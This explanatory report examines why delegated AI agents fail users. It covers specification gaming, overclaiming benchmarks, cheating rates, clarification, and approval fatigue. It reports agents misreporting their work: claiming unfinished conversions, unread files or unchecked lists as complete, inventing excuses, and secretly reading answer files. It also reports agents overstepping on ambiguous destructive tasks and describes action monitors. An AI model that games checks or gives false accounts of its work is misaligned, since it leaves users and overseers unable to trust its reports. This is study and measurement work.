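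Keeping some test cases hidden from the loop is an easier safeguard. On Wahi's largest test set, prompt revisions raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases the loop could use and by 10.5 points on the 19 hidden from it. He considers this his only defensible evidence that the improvements generalise. The result is encouraging, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two cases, and repeating a test could change the result by one case.

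For the outage list, the manager's company could compare the table with server logs of every failed request between 09:10 and 11:40, and remove accounts that the billing system marks as tests. Neither check depends on the brief, so both could expose its mistakes. A program could also check the email outbox, but only after the emails had been sent. Retries increase that risk because the subagent has the email tool on every attempt. If it has a 5% chance of sending the apologies on any one attempt, it has a 23% chance of doing so at least once in five. To prevent this, the judge would have to check each of the subagent's actions before it happens, as the monitor does in Xu and colleagues' Source defence.

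## Specification gaming as an explanation of the gap

In Wahi's contract-review system, a prompt became better suited to its judge without making the agent more precise at finding defects. Some researchers think that training has a similar effect on models themselves. If so, a subagent would work towards whatever is counted as success, and an orchestrator would write briefs that make success easy to report. Part of the gap between what users want and what they get would then have little to do with missing information, and a fuller brief would not close that part.

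### What counts as specification gaming

*Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), gives the usual definition of the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One of the roughly 60 cases they had collected involved a simulated robot meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot raised that face by turning the block upside down instead of stacking it.

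The definition doesn't mention motive, and Krakovna and colleagues blame the reward rather than the learning algorithm. Read literally, the definition would also cover a subagent that searches for failed logins because the outage brief told it to. But that subagent had no way of knowing what the manager wanted, so calling its behaviour gaming adds nothing to calling the brief underspecified. Gaming is a separate explanation only if the model follows the test instead of the purpose even when it has enough information to tell them apart. Such a model's behaviour changes when the test changes.

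Suppose the outage brief had said "leave out all test accounts", and the subagent reported removing them all but returned a table that still contained a dozen. At least four explanations would fit, and three tests help distinguish them.

| Explanation | What the subagent did | If the brief spells out the rule | If someone asks afterwards | Direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest misreading | Took "test account" to mean a name containing "test" | Error disappears | It defends the list | Either way |
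| Inability | Could not see the field that marks test accounts | Error remains | It may not know | Either way |
| Carelessness | Filtered only one of its two queries | Error may become rarer | It finds the slip if it looks again | Either way |
| Specification gaming | Removed the obvious ones and called the job done | Error disappears, or moves to something nobody checks | It often admits the shortfall at once | Towards apparent success |

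None of these tests is decisive alone. Spelling out the rule can fix the output whether the model misread the instruction or exploited a loophole. A model that admits a shortfall may have noticed it only when asked. The direction of the errors is probably the best evidence, but seeing a pattern requires counting many errors in both directions. In this case that would include real customers wrongly removed as test accounts, which a careless filter would also produce.

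### How training could reward apparent success

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, argued in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that this process had taught current models to seek the appearance of success. A notice in the LessWrong discussion of the report lays out the older argument behind this view:

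1. Training can favour one behaviour over another only if the grader can tell them apart.
2. On tasks that are hard to check, graders can't tell good work from work that looks good.
3. Making work look good costs less than making it good.
4. Training on such tasks therefore produces models that aim to look successful, and that do much worse wherever nobody can easily check.

Greenblatt calls the result "apparent-success-seeking". Applying the argument to delegation also requires assuming that the habit carries over from training to a subagent's everyday work and that it affects how an orchestrator writes briefs.

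The first step is hard to dispute, but what a grader can distinguish depends on what it sees. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that a grader can check whether an agent did the work if it has the full record of the agent's actions, but not if it has only the final message. For the second step, they cite OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

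The third step holds for long or tedious jobs. On short ones, doing the work may take hardly more effort than claiming to have done it. Smyth and colleagues note that the same behaviour could then arise in another way, called goal misgeneralisation. If models in training always did the work they reported, a model could have learned to aim for reporting a task complete rather than completing it, and shown no sign of this until it met a much bigger job. Better graders alone would not help, because no grader would have rewarded a false claim. Training would also need tasks on which a model with the wrong goal would report work it had not done.

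Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, they used versions of o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented articles and memos. In one copy's texts, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

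The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had read that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had read that the grader rewards honesty. The early version's rates were 40% and 24%. The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents, so it already behaved as though finishing was what counted. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents also made honesty more salient in general, so they rely on the gap between the two copies. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a related benchmark result in which reinforcement learning raised the rate at which models exploited flaws in their tasks from 0.6% to 13.9%.

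These results support the fourth step, though OpenAI never released those versions of o3, and safety training may weaken the habit. They don't show whether the habit affects briefs, and most of the evidence on that question comes from Greenblatt's own use of Claude.

### Greenblatt's long runs

Greenblatt worked mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often in a system where a planning agent starts worker agents and leaves them to run unsupervised. Many of his tasks were very hard or difficult to check, and he warns that this makes the problems he describes more common than in ordinary use.

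With large, fuzzy tasks, Opus 4.5 "pretty consistently" left parts undone and then reported that it had finished. In one case, a user asked it to convert a program so that its operations could run without blocking one another and could stop partway. It added new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its report, it called this an "additive approach" that preserved compatibility. When the user asked directly whether it had converted the program, it said no.

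The skipped parts tended to be the harder ones, where a failure would have been obvious, so the errors tended to make the work look more successful than it was. Claude also admitted the errors when asked. If Claude had simply misread the task, stating the requirement more forcefully should have helped more than it did. Claude often ignored instructions to work thoroughly and not stop early. A checklist that included a review by a subagent worked better, but Claude would answer the reviewer's objections by citing nonexistent time limits. Greenblatt then added a program that let Claude stop only after typing that the checklist was complete, and Claude sometimes typed this when it was false.

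Some of this may not be gaming. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before its context window filled up, and Greenblatt thinks it may have learned to avoid running out of space. That would explain why it stopped early, but not why it claimed to have finished.

His evidence on briefs comes from cases where the models started reviewer subagents themselves. They sometimes wrote instructions that led to "much less serious or critical reviews". He tentatively attributes this to a general learned tendency to play down problems. He doesn't say how often it happened or quote the instructions, so this evidence only weakly supports the premise about briefs.

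A model may also write a weak reviewer brief simply because it forgets what reviewers need. Models in *PerspectiveGap* also tended to leave reviewers short of background, although no subagent acted on those briefs and a lenient review would have gained the models nothing. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have a model write reviewer briefs for a piece of its own work and for the same work labelled as another model's. The brief for its own work should be gentler if the model is seeking an easy pass, but about as weak as the other if it is only forgetting what reviewers need.

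Greenblatt saw most cheating when a task was very hard and had no clear automatic grading, and when the instructions did not rule out a shortcut close to something legitimate. For example, an agent building a software exploit may reasonably simulate one part while it works on another. Some agents then presented a mostly simulated result as a full success. On some tasks like this, he saw cheating well over half the time.

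He could often prevent the worst cases by saying explicitly what counts as cheating, telling the agents to keep track of it, and having reviewers look for it periodically, though milder overstatement persisted. He made these changes together, so the improvement can't be attributed to the wording alone, but the pattern suggests that underspecification and gaming make each other worse, because an agent can exploit a gap in a brief. For the outage task, a useful extra line might be: "If you can't identify every test account, list the doubtful ones separately and do not report them as removed." It rules out the false claim and makes clear that an honest partial result is acceptable.

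### Replies and forecasts

Greenblatt calls his explanation speculative. He suspects that something like motivated reasoning, rather than a deliberate plan, drives the behaviour, and says that in many of his examples he can't clearly distinguish bad motives from limited ability. He gave about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. He expected similar behaviour to persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

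In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who works at an AI laboratory agreed with the description and said the problems were more common than they had thought. But the commenter argued that the problem is easier to detect and less dangerous because current models follow learned habits instead of scheming, and "will generally admit to them when asked directly". Greenblatt agreed with much of this but thought some OpenAI models had reasoned about their graders fairly consistently. A second commenter saw progress on the problem but doubted it was keeping pace with the use of AI in higher-stakes work. A third reported that Claude Opus 4.7, released a few days after the report, was better at finishing whole jobs.

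One case quoted in the thread shows that asking the model does not always work. Claude Mythos Preview had assigned a subtask to a subagent that never started. When the user asked why the work was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking would only slow things down. The case comes from an Anthropic system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a model, and may involve a pre-release version. A user here would do better to check the subagent's activity log than to ask again.

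### Reviews reported as complete

OverclaimBench (Smyth and colleagues, September 2026) provides counts rather than impressions like these. Coding agents review collections of 100 to 519 files and write a one-page report on each. The five tasks include auditing the security of a billing service and checking mathematical proofs. The prompt asks the agent to explain how it scoped its review, and the researchers compare its answer with a record of which files it opened. They use a lenient standard, counting a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it.

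Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across 12 models. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of review misleading. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The files fit in every proprietary model's context window, so a lack of space does not explain why those models left some unread.

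The agents' errors tended to make their work look more successful than it was, but the study only looked for errors of that kind. It automatically classed any run that covered every file as complete, so it can't show how often agents understated their work. Still, carelessness alone seems unlikely to explain the errors. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Losing track of a few files would explain only the second group's claims. Smyth and colleagues draw no conclusion about intent, but offer specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation as possible explanations.

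The false claims also hid missed defects. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that had covered every file missed 32.4%.

In a separate experiment on delegation, six Claude and GPT models did the same five tasks in 600 runs with subagents forbidden and 600 with subagents required. The counts in the last three rows are calculated from the published percentages.

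| Result | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that missed a file | 342 | 195 |
| Missed a file and claimed full coverage | 207 | 98 |
| Missed a file and did not mention it | 69 | 85 |
| Missed a file and admitted it | 66 | 12 |

Smyth and colleagues correctly conclude that subagents improve coverage but not honesty, because the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Misleading reports still fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, because more reviews were complete. However, users would almost never get a warning when a review was incomplete.

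The shift from false claims to silence could have a cause other than gaming. An orchestrator that leaves the reading to subagents relies mostly on their reports, so if one of them skips a file without saying so, the orchestrator may have no sign of a gap to disclose. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5, which the study quotes, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". One agent's overclaim could then reach the user through another agent that accepted it as true. The coverage figures combine the orchestrator's reading with that of its subagents, so they don't show where a false claim began. A program could catch many of these gaps by comparing the files the subagents opened with those they were supposed to review.

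### Current rates

Several 2026 benchmarks give agents a chance to take a shortcut and count how many take it. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents in September on ten kinds of task. In a typical task, an agent writes a story for a job interviewer, and a log file happens to reveal where another candidate's story is. An agent is counted as cheating if it tries to read that story, but not if it only notices the log.

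Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall score, at 11%, although it cheated in 62% of the mathematics tasks. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 39%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46% and GPT-6 Astra scored 47%. Kimi K3, GPT-6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 all scored between 70% and 78%. One of the ten parts measures how far an agent shifts its estimates to please the user, so the totals are not purely rates of cheating. They also don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, where tempting files may be rarer.

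Phan and colleagues also added a short reminder to the prompts, which comes close to the test of stating the missing requirement. (They left out the game of Go here, so one baseline differs slightly from the scores above.)

| Agent | Usual prompt | Told to do its own work | Told "Don't cheat!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 4% | 3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 16% | 13% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 22% | 17% |
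| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 80% | 59% |

"Don't cheat!" adds no information about what counts as cheating, so a misreading of what the tasks allowed doesn't easily explain why Astra cheated less when told this. In two of the tasks, the original prompt already banned computing with code, though not reading the answer file. Astra cheated in every run of those tasks with the usual prompt and in only 5% with "Don't cheat!". It evidently could work out what the user would object to, and a reminder was usually enough to make it act accordingly.

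The reminder might also have worked by suggesting that someone would check. However, agents that said they suspected the task was testing their honesty cheated in 74.6% of runs, compared with 62.3% for the rest. This is only a correlation, but it doesn't suggest that suspicion alone keeps agents honest. Gemini is unlikely to have misread its instructions, since it cheated slightly more after being told to solve the problem itself. A misreading is even less likely for Claude Opus 5 in a protein-design task, where it wrote that using a colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities and then opened the colleague's file in the next step.

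A demand that no agent can meet honestly may also provoke cheating. The original prompt for a chess test described it as a measure of the agent's ability to beat the best chess programs. When Phan and colleagues changed only that sentence, to refer to playing "other players", the share of games in which Astra secretly consulted a chess engine fell from 90% to 15%, and Fable's share fell from 30% to zero. Each figure comes from only 20 games, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain. An orchestrator that sets an impossible target could plausibly provoke the same kind of cheating.

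Stating a rule helped less in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Adding a validation rule to the prompt lowered the overall cheating rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while the rates of most other agents changed by less than the margin of error. A rule that works well for one subagent may therefore have little effect if a different model replaces it.

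Company documents and outside evaluations report similar behaviour. According to Greenblatt, the system card for Mythos Preview reports it at a rate of about 20% on impossible tasks, even with clear instructions not to cheat. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an evaluation group, detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. All these figures depend on how hard the tasks are and how tempting the shortcuts are, so none of them is a general rate for delegated work.

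### Losses that gain nothing

Many delegation failures give the model no advantage. An orchestrator that mistakes a new novel for a song saves no effort and gets a wrong answer. A builder in AppSci-Bench that failed to pass on a field name only lowered its own score. GPT-5.6 Sol often left out the user's limits when it led a team, but all-Sol teams almost never exceeded those limits as a result. A writer who misjudges what the reader knows would make all these mistakes even without trying to look successful.

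Gaming is a poor explanation for errors that make a brief harder to satisfy. "Where possible" in the outage brief makes success easier to claim, but Yan complains that manager agents are too prescriptive, and the model that rewrote Caulfield's film category added a condition that fewer films could meet. A model looking for an easy pass would have little reason to add requirements. Better graders could therefore make subagents' reports more honest without stopping the orchestrator from omitting the ban on sending.

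## Asking a human: clarification and approval

The model may lack information that only the user has, which is a simpler explanation than gaming. The incident report doesn't settle whether "hit" includes customers who only noticed slow pages, so even an orchestrator that isn't gaming the task has to guess or ask the manager.

Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, measured how much such information can matter. They took everyday tasks in nine simulated apps, such as shopping and sending email, and changed each one so that the agent needed something from the user. When the simulated user refused to answer, GPT-5.5 completed 12.8% of the tasks. When its prompt included everything the user knew, it completed 78.1%, not far below the 85.3% for the original tasks.

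When GPT-5.5 had to ask for the information, it scored 41.8%, so having a user available closed less than half of the gap. That score also required it to ask every necessary question. Chen and colleagues removed the information on purpose, so these figures don't measure how often users leave out something essential.

### Clarification, approval and review

An agent can involve the user in three ways:

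| | What it settles | When | Outage example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | What the user wants | Before or during the work | "Does 'hit' include customers whose data exports failed?" |
| Approval | What the agent may do | Just before an action | "May I send these 212 apologies now?" |
| Review | Whether the result is acceptable | After the work | The manager reads through the list |

A manager who approves sending the emails has not confirmed that the list is right, and may assume that the assistant already checked it. Nor does the assistant have permission to send anything just because someone has answered its question about "hit". Reviewing the table takes little effort and can catch errors, but it comes too late for emails already sent.

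AppWorld-UL also includes impossible requests, such as exchanging a shirt for a size that is out of stock. The agent must report the problem and let the user choose an alternative. In the outage task, the request would be impossible if the database had no way to identify test accounts. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of six models overall, succeeded on 61.8% of the impossible requests, 60.8% of the tasks that needed confirmation and 50.0% of those that needed clarification. It succeeded on 35.7% of the tasks that combined these problems.

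### When a question is worth asking

Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess and c the cost of asking. If the user's answer would settle the matter, asking pays when

p × L > c

Suppose answering a question takes the manager three minutes, including the time to get back to other work. This number and the others here are invented.

| Undecided point | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost if wrong | Expected cost | Better choice |
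|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the columns | 50% | 1 minute | 0.5 minutes | Guess |
| Whether failed exports count | 30% | 40 minutes | 12 minutes | Ask |
| Whether to send the emails now | 5% | 600 minutes | 30 minutes | Ask |

An agent that is 95% sure it is allowed to send the emails should still ask, because a mistake would do so much harm. Sometimes it can make a mistake less harmful instead of asking. If the subagent lists the failed exports separately, the manager can delete them in a minute, and the expected time lost by guessing falls to 0.3 minutes.

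*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of asking: the interruption, the delay to the work, and the loss of trust in an agent that asks too much. It measures the benefits of questions and how agents react to a busy user, but it doesn't assign a value to the user's time.

### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell described what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine share the person's payoff, but only the person knows what it is. The machine therefore does better if it learns what the person wants. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the same researchers considered a machine that can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person decide.

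Let U be the value of the action to the person. Acting is worth E[U] on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. If the machine defers, a person who knows U allows the action only when U is positive, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose sending the apologies now is worth 1 to the impatient manager and −10 to the cautious one, and the agent is 95% sure it is working for the impatient one. Sending without asking is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 on average. Asking first is worth 0.95, because the cautious manager would refuse. If the agent were certain it was working for the impatient manager, both choices would be worth 1, so it would gain nothing by asking.

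When an orchestrator writes "the manager wants apologies sent," the subagent reads a statement of fact, even though the orchestrator may have been only 95% sure. The brief could instead say "I think the manager wants these sent today, but this is not confirmed," which would give the subagent a reason to ask.

### Questions that stop at the orchestrator

A subagent may be able to ask only the orchestrator. This works when the handoff left out an instruction, such as the ban on sending, because the orchestrator has the manager's message.

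Asking the orchestrator doesn't work for an elicitation gap. If the subagent asks whether failed exports count, the orchestrator has no more information than it did when it wrote "failed login", and it may just repeat its guess. That leaves the subagent worse off, because the guess now looks like a confirmed decision.

For such a question to reach the manager, the subagent has to raise it and the orchestrator has to identify it as one it can't answer. If each happened 40% of the time, independently, only 16% of the questions would reach the manager. The orchestrator would then have to relay the answer accurately to the subagent. It could reduce these risks by answering only with quotations from the user and forwarding every other question.

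A separate program can also decide when to involve the user. ProvenanceGuard (She et al.) intercepts each tool call and checks whether the context supports the choice of tool, the values sent to it and the reading of the user's request. If that support is missing, the system can block the call and ask the user. Its error rate on misaligned actions was 2.1% on one benchmark and 18.7% on another, compared with 44.3% and 32.4% for an ordinary model judge. It also interfered with 13.0% of successful tasks, compared with 31.2% for the judge.

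In a subagent, however, the brief replaces the user's request, so a search for failed logins would pass this check, just as it passes a judge that has only the brief.

### Agents that guess

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents stop to ask when an instruction is unclear. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. Each task has 32 wordings, which vary in how clearly they state the action and its target, and in how much damage a mistake could do. The agents could act without approval. The percentages below are shares of all runs.

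| Harness and model | Asked a question | Acted safely | Wrong target or too broad an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

When the agents did act, they overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases, depending on the set-up. They asked more often as the target became less clear (higher p in the rule above), but the possible damage (L) made almost no difference. They acted in 65.5% of runs where a mistake would have been contained and in 64.0% of runs where it could have affected shared or live systems.

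Ji and colleagues suggest that when a target is unclear, an agent has an obvious question to ask, such as which branch to delete, while the danger of an action doesn't point to any missing fact. In the apology email example, though, danger is the main reason to ask.

Codex-5.1-mini asked the user questions three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex gives it an explicit tool for asking. But it overstepped equally often in both and acted safely less often in Codex. The extra questions apparently replaced safe actions and silent stops rather than harmful actions. So a model with a tool for asking the user can ask more often without asking at the right moments. Most of the models here are small, and stronger models may judge better when to ask.

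### What asking gains

LHAW, published in February 2026, measures what happens when someone does answer an agent's questions. A model first divides a task's instructions into pieces and estimates how much harm it would do to remove each piece and how easily an agent could guess the missing content. Pu and colleagues then delete one or two pieces, favouring those that are important and hard to guess.

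Next, the researchers run agents on the shortened instructions to see whether the missing pieces matter. The agents fail every time on some versions, fail only sometimes on others, and reliably fill the gap on others. The researchers discard versions that have become a different, valid task, which leaves 285 versions covering office work, software repair and the use of online tools.

Agents can call a tool named `ask_user`, which sends a question to a model playing the user. That model has the full instructions, but it answers only questions about the deleted pieces and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgement. The next table covers the 100 versions that involve online tools. A version counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

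| Model | Runs with a question | Success without asking | Success with asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

Asking helped every model a great deal, although none matched its score with complete instructions, which had ranged from 87% to 100%. In office work, the gains were only 4 to 7 points. In software repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and improved from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%. An earlier study of software repair, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), found that asking improved results by up to 74%, but that models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones.

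Asking also recovered many of the missing constraints. With online tools, GPT-5.2's success on task versions without a constraint rose from 32.7% to 77.6%. Huang and colleagues estimate that questions help agents finish work but prevent few constraint violations. The two findings seem to conflict, but the benchmarks use "constraint" differently. LHAW's constraints include thresholds and filters, such as the definition of a "top" customer, and an agent often can't get the right answer without them. An agent can still finish its work without knowing about a ban on sending.

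Some models gained far more from each question than others. On the online tool tasks, Sonnet 4.5 needed about six questions for each additional task it solved, and GPT-5.2 needed about 14. GPT-5.2 might still be the better choice where mistakes have serious consequences, but someone with little time to answer questions would probably prefer Sonnet.

The researchers also varied what they told Sonnet about the user. When they said the user was sitting beside it and waiting to help, Sonnet asked 266 questions, up from 186, but its partial-credit score rose by only 2.3 points. When they said the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and its score fell by 6.6 points. An orchestrator could therefore influence how often its subagents ask questions by telling them how available the user is.

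The most common flaw in the agents' questions was packing several into one. Combining questions reduces interruptions, but agents in AppWorld-UL sometimes lost track of which answer belonged to which question. Other agents asked the right question but forgot an earlier requirement after getting the answer. On failed tasks, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions, and fewer than half of the questions they did ask were necessary.

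A vague phrase can do more harm than a missing detail. When Pu and colleagues replaced details with wording like "the file" instead of deleting them, agents often confidently assumed the wrong thing. "Where possible" in the outage brief carries a similar risk, because the subagent has an instruction about test accounts and may not notice that it is too vague.

### Answers that arrive late

Information may be less useful halfway through a task than at the start. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into small pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. The tasks included writing code, database queries and summaries. If the conversation ran to the end, the model had received all the information in the original instruction.

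Across 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average when the model got an instruction in pieces over several messages than when it got the whole instruction at once. When the models got all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list, they kept about 95% of their original scores, so the new wording was not the main cause of the drop. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then build on their own wrong answers. They could still do well in their best runs, but the difference between good and bad runs more than doubled.

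By the end of these conversations, the user had supplied everything the task required, but the models used it badly. This limits how much missing information can explain. It also limits the argument in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that the models fail because the conversation leaves the user's intent ambiguous, which a larger model can't fix.

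Liu and colleagues' remedy is more convincing than their diagnosis. A "mediator" model uses guidelines learned from earlier failures to turn the conversation into one complete instruction for a second model. They report that this recovers a substantial part of the loss. An orchestrator does the same thing when it writes a new brief after getting an answer, so delegation can help here.

Repeating the requirements within the same conversation helped less than starting with all of them. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the requirements were spread across several messages, 76.6% when a final message repeated them all, and 93.0% with the original instruction. So once the manager has explained what "hit" means, the orchestrator should probably send a complete brief to a new subagent rather than correct the one that built the wrong list. The new subagent would have to learn the database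 again, but the old answer wouldn't influence its work.

Newer models have improved only somewhat. Laban reported in an update that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33% (The Decoder, *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*). In September 2026, Li, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and found that the loss depended heavily on both the task and the model (*What If LLMs Ate Their Words*).

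They also replayed conversations after replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". On average this raised scores by just 0.027 on a 0-to-1 scale. But in 63.7% of 237 conversations chosen because they had gone badly, replacing one particular reply improved the result. Some of those improvements may have come from a lucky second attempt, although a control test with Qwen3-14B suggests that not all did.

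Training can also reduce the problem. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, taught five small models to wait or ask for details until they had enough information. On mathematics problems, the models then scored 92% to 100% of what they had scored when given everything in one message.

### What users do not know yet

Asking works only if the user has an answer. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, an interview study, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (January 2026) asked 16 professionals highly experienced with AI to plan a project lasting several months. Each participant had 20 minutes to write a brief for a colleague and another 20 to write one for an AI system.

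The briefs for AI averaged 346 words, and those for colleagues averaged 175. Participants tended to give a colleague a goal and room to explore, but for the AI they specified exact outputs, approved sources and points at which it had to stop. One participant required a daily report, and another told the AI to wait for approval of its search criteria before starting a literature review. Participants expected an AI to "steamroll" ahead without such instructions, and wanted one that would question the goal and clear up ambiguities before it began.

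No AI carried out these projects, so the study shows what experienced users think an AI needs but doesn't test whether the longer briefs would work better. All the participants came from the researchers' institution.

Petridis and colleagues point to earlier research on crowdsourcing, in which people who handed out complex work often began with only a vague idea of what they needed and learned the rest by seeing wrong results. Petridis and colleagues therefore suggest that an AI produce rough drafts early, so that users can discover what they want. Likewise, a manager who hasn't decided whether slow pages count may find it easier to judge the cases of three real customers who had them than to answer an abstract question.

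The simulated users in LHAW and AppWorld-UL have every answer ready, so those benchmarks don't test what happens when a user doesn't. The best model in AppSci-Bench obtained only 65% of the requirements, even though the simulated user knew all of them.

### Approval by habit

People can also give answers without thinking. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command or take a similar step. That figure is only weak evidence of this by itself, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

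Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results when it made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans, so it had an interest in how the comparison came out. The testers also had less to lose in an artificial environment than in their own projects. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

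Deferring to a human loses most of its benefit if the human approves requests inattentively. In the earlier example, asking before sending the emails was worth 0.95 because the cautious manager always refused. If that manager refused only 13.6% of the time, asking would be worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.864 × 10, or about 0.52. Sending without asking was worth 0.45, so a small penalty for asking could cancel the advantage.

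Delegation makes this worse by adding more requests. The 15-agent teams in Xu and colleagues' benchmark made 69 tool calls per task, so a manager who had to approve each call would reach the fiftieth request before the first task was finished.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, although a plan also contains more to disagree with than a single command. So it makes sense to ask for approval rarely, and to include the information the user needs to decide. For the outage task, the request might read: "Send 212 apology emails? You told me not to send anything yet, and 14 of these customers are doubtful cases."
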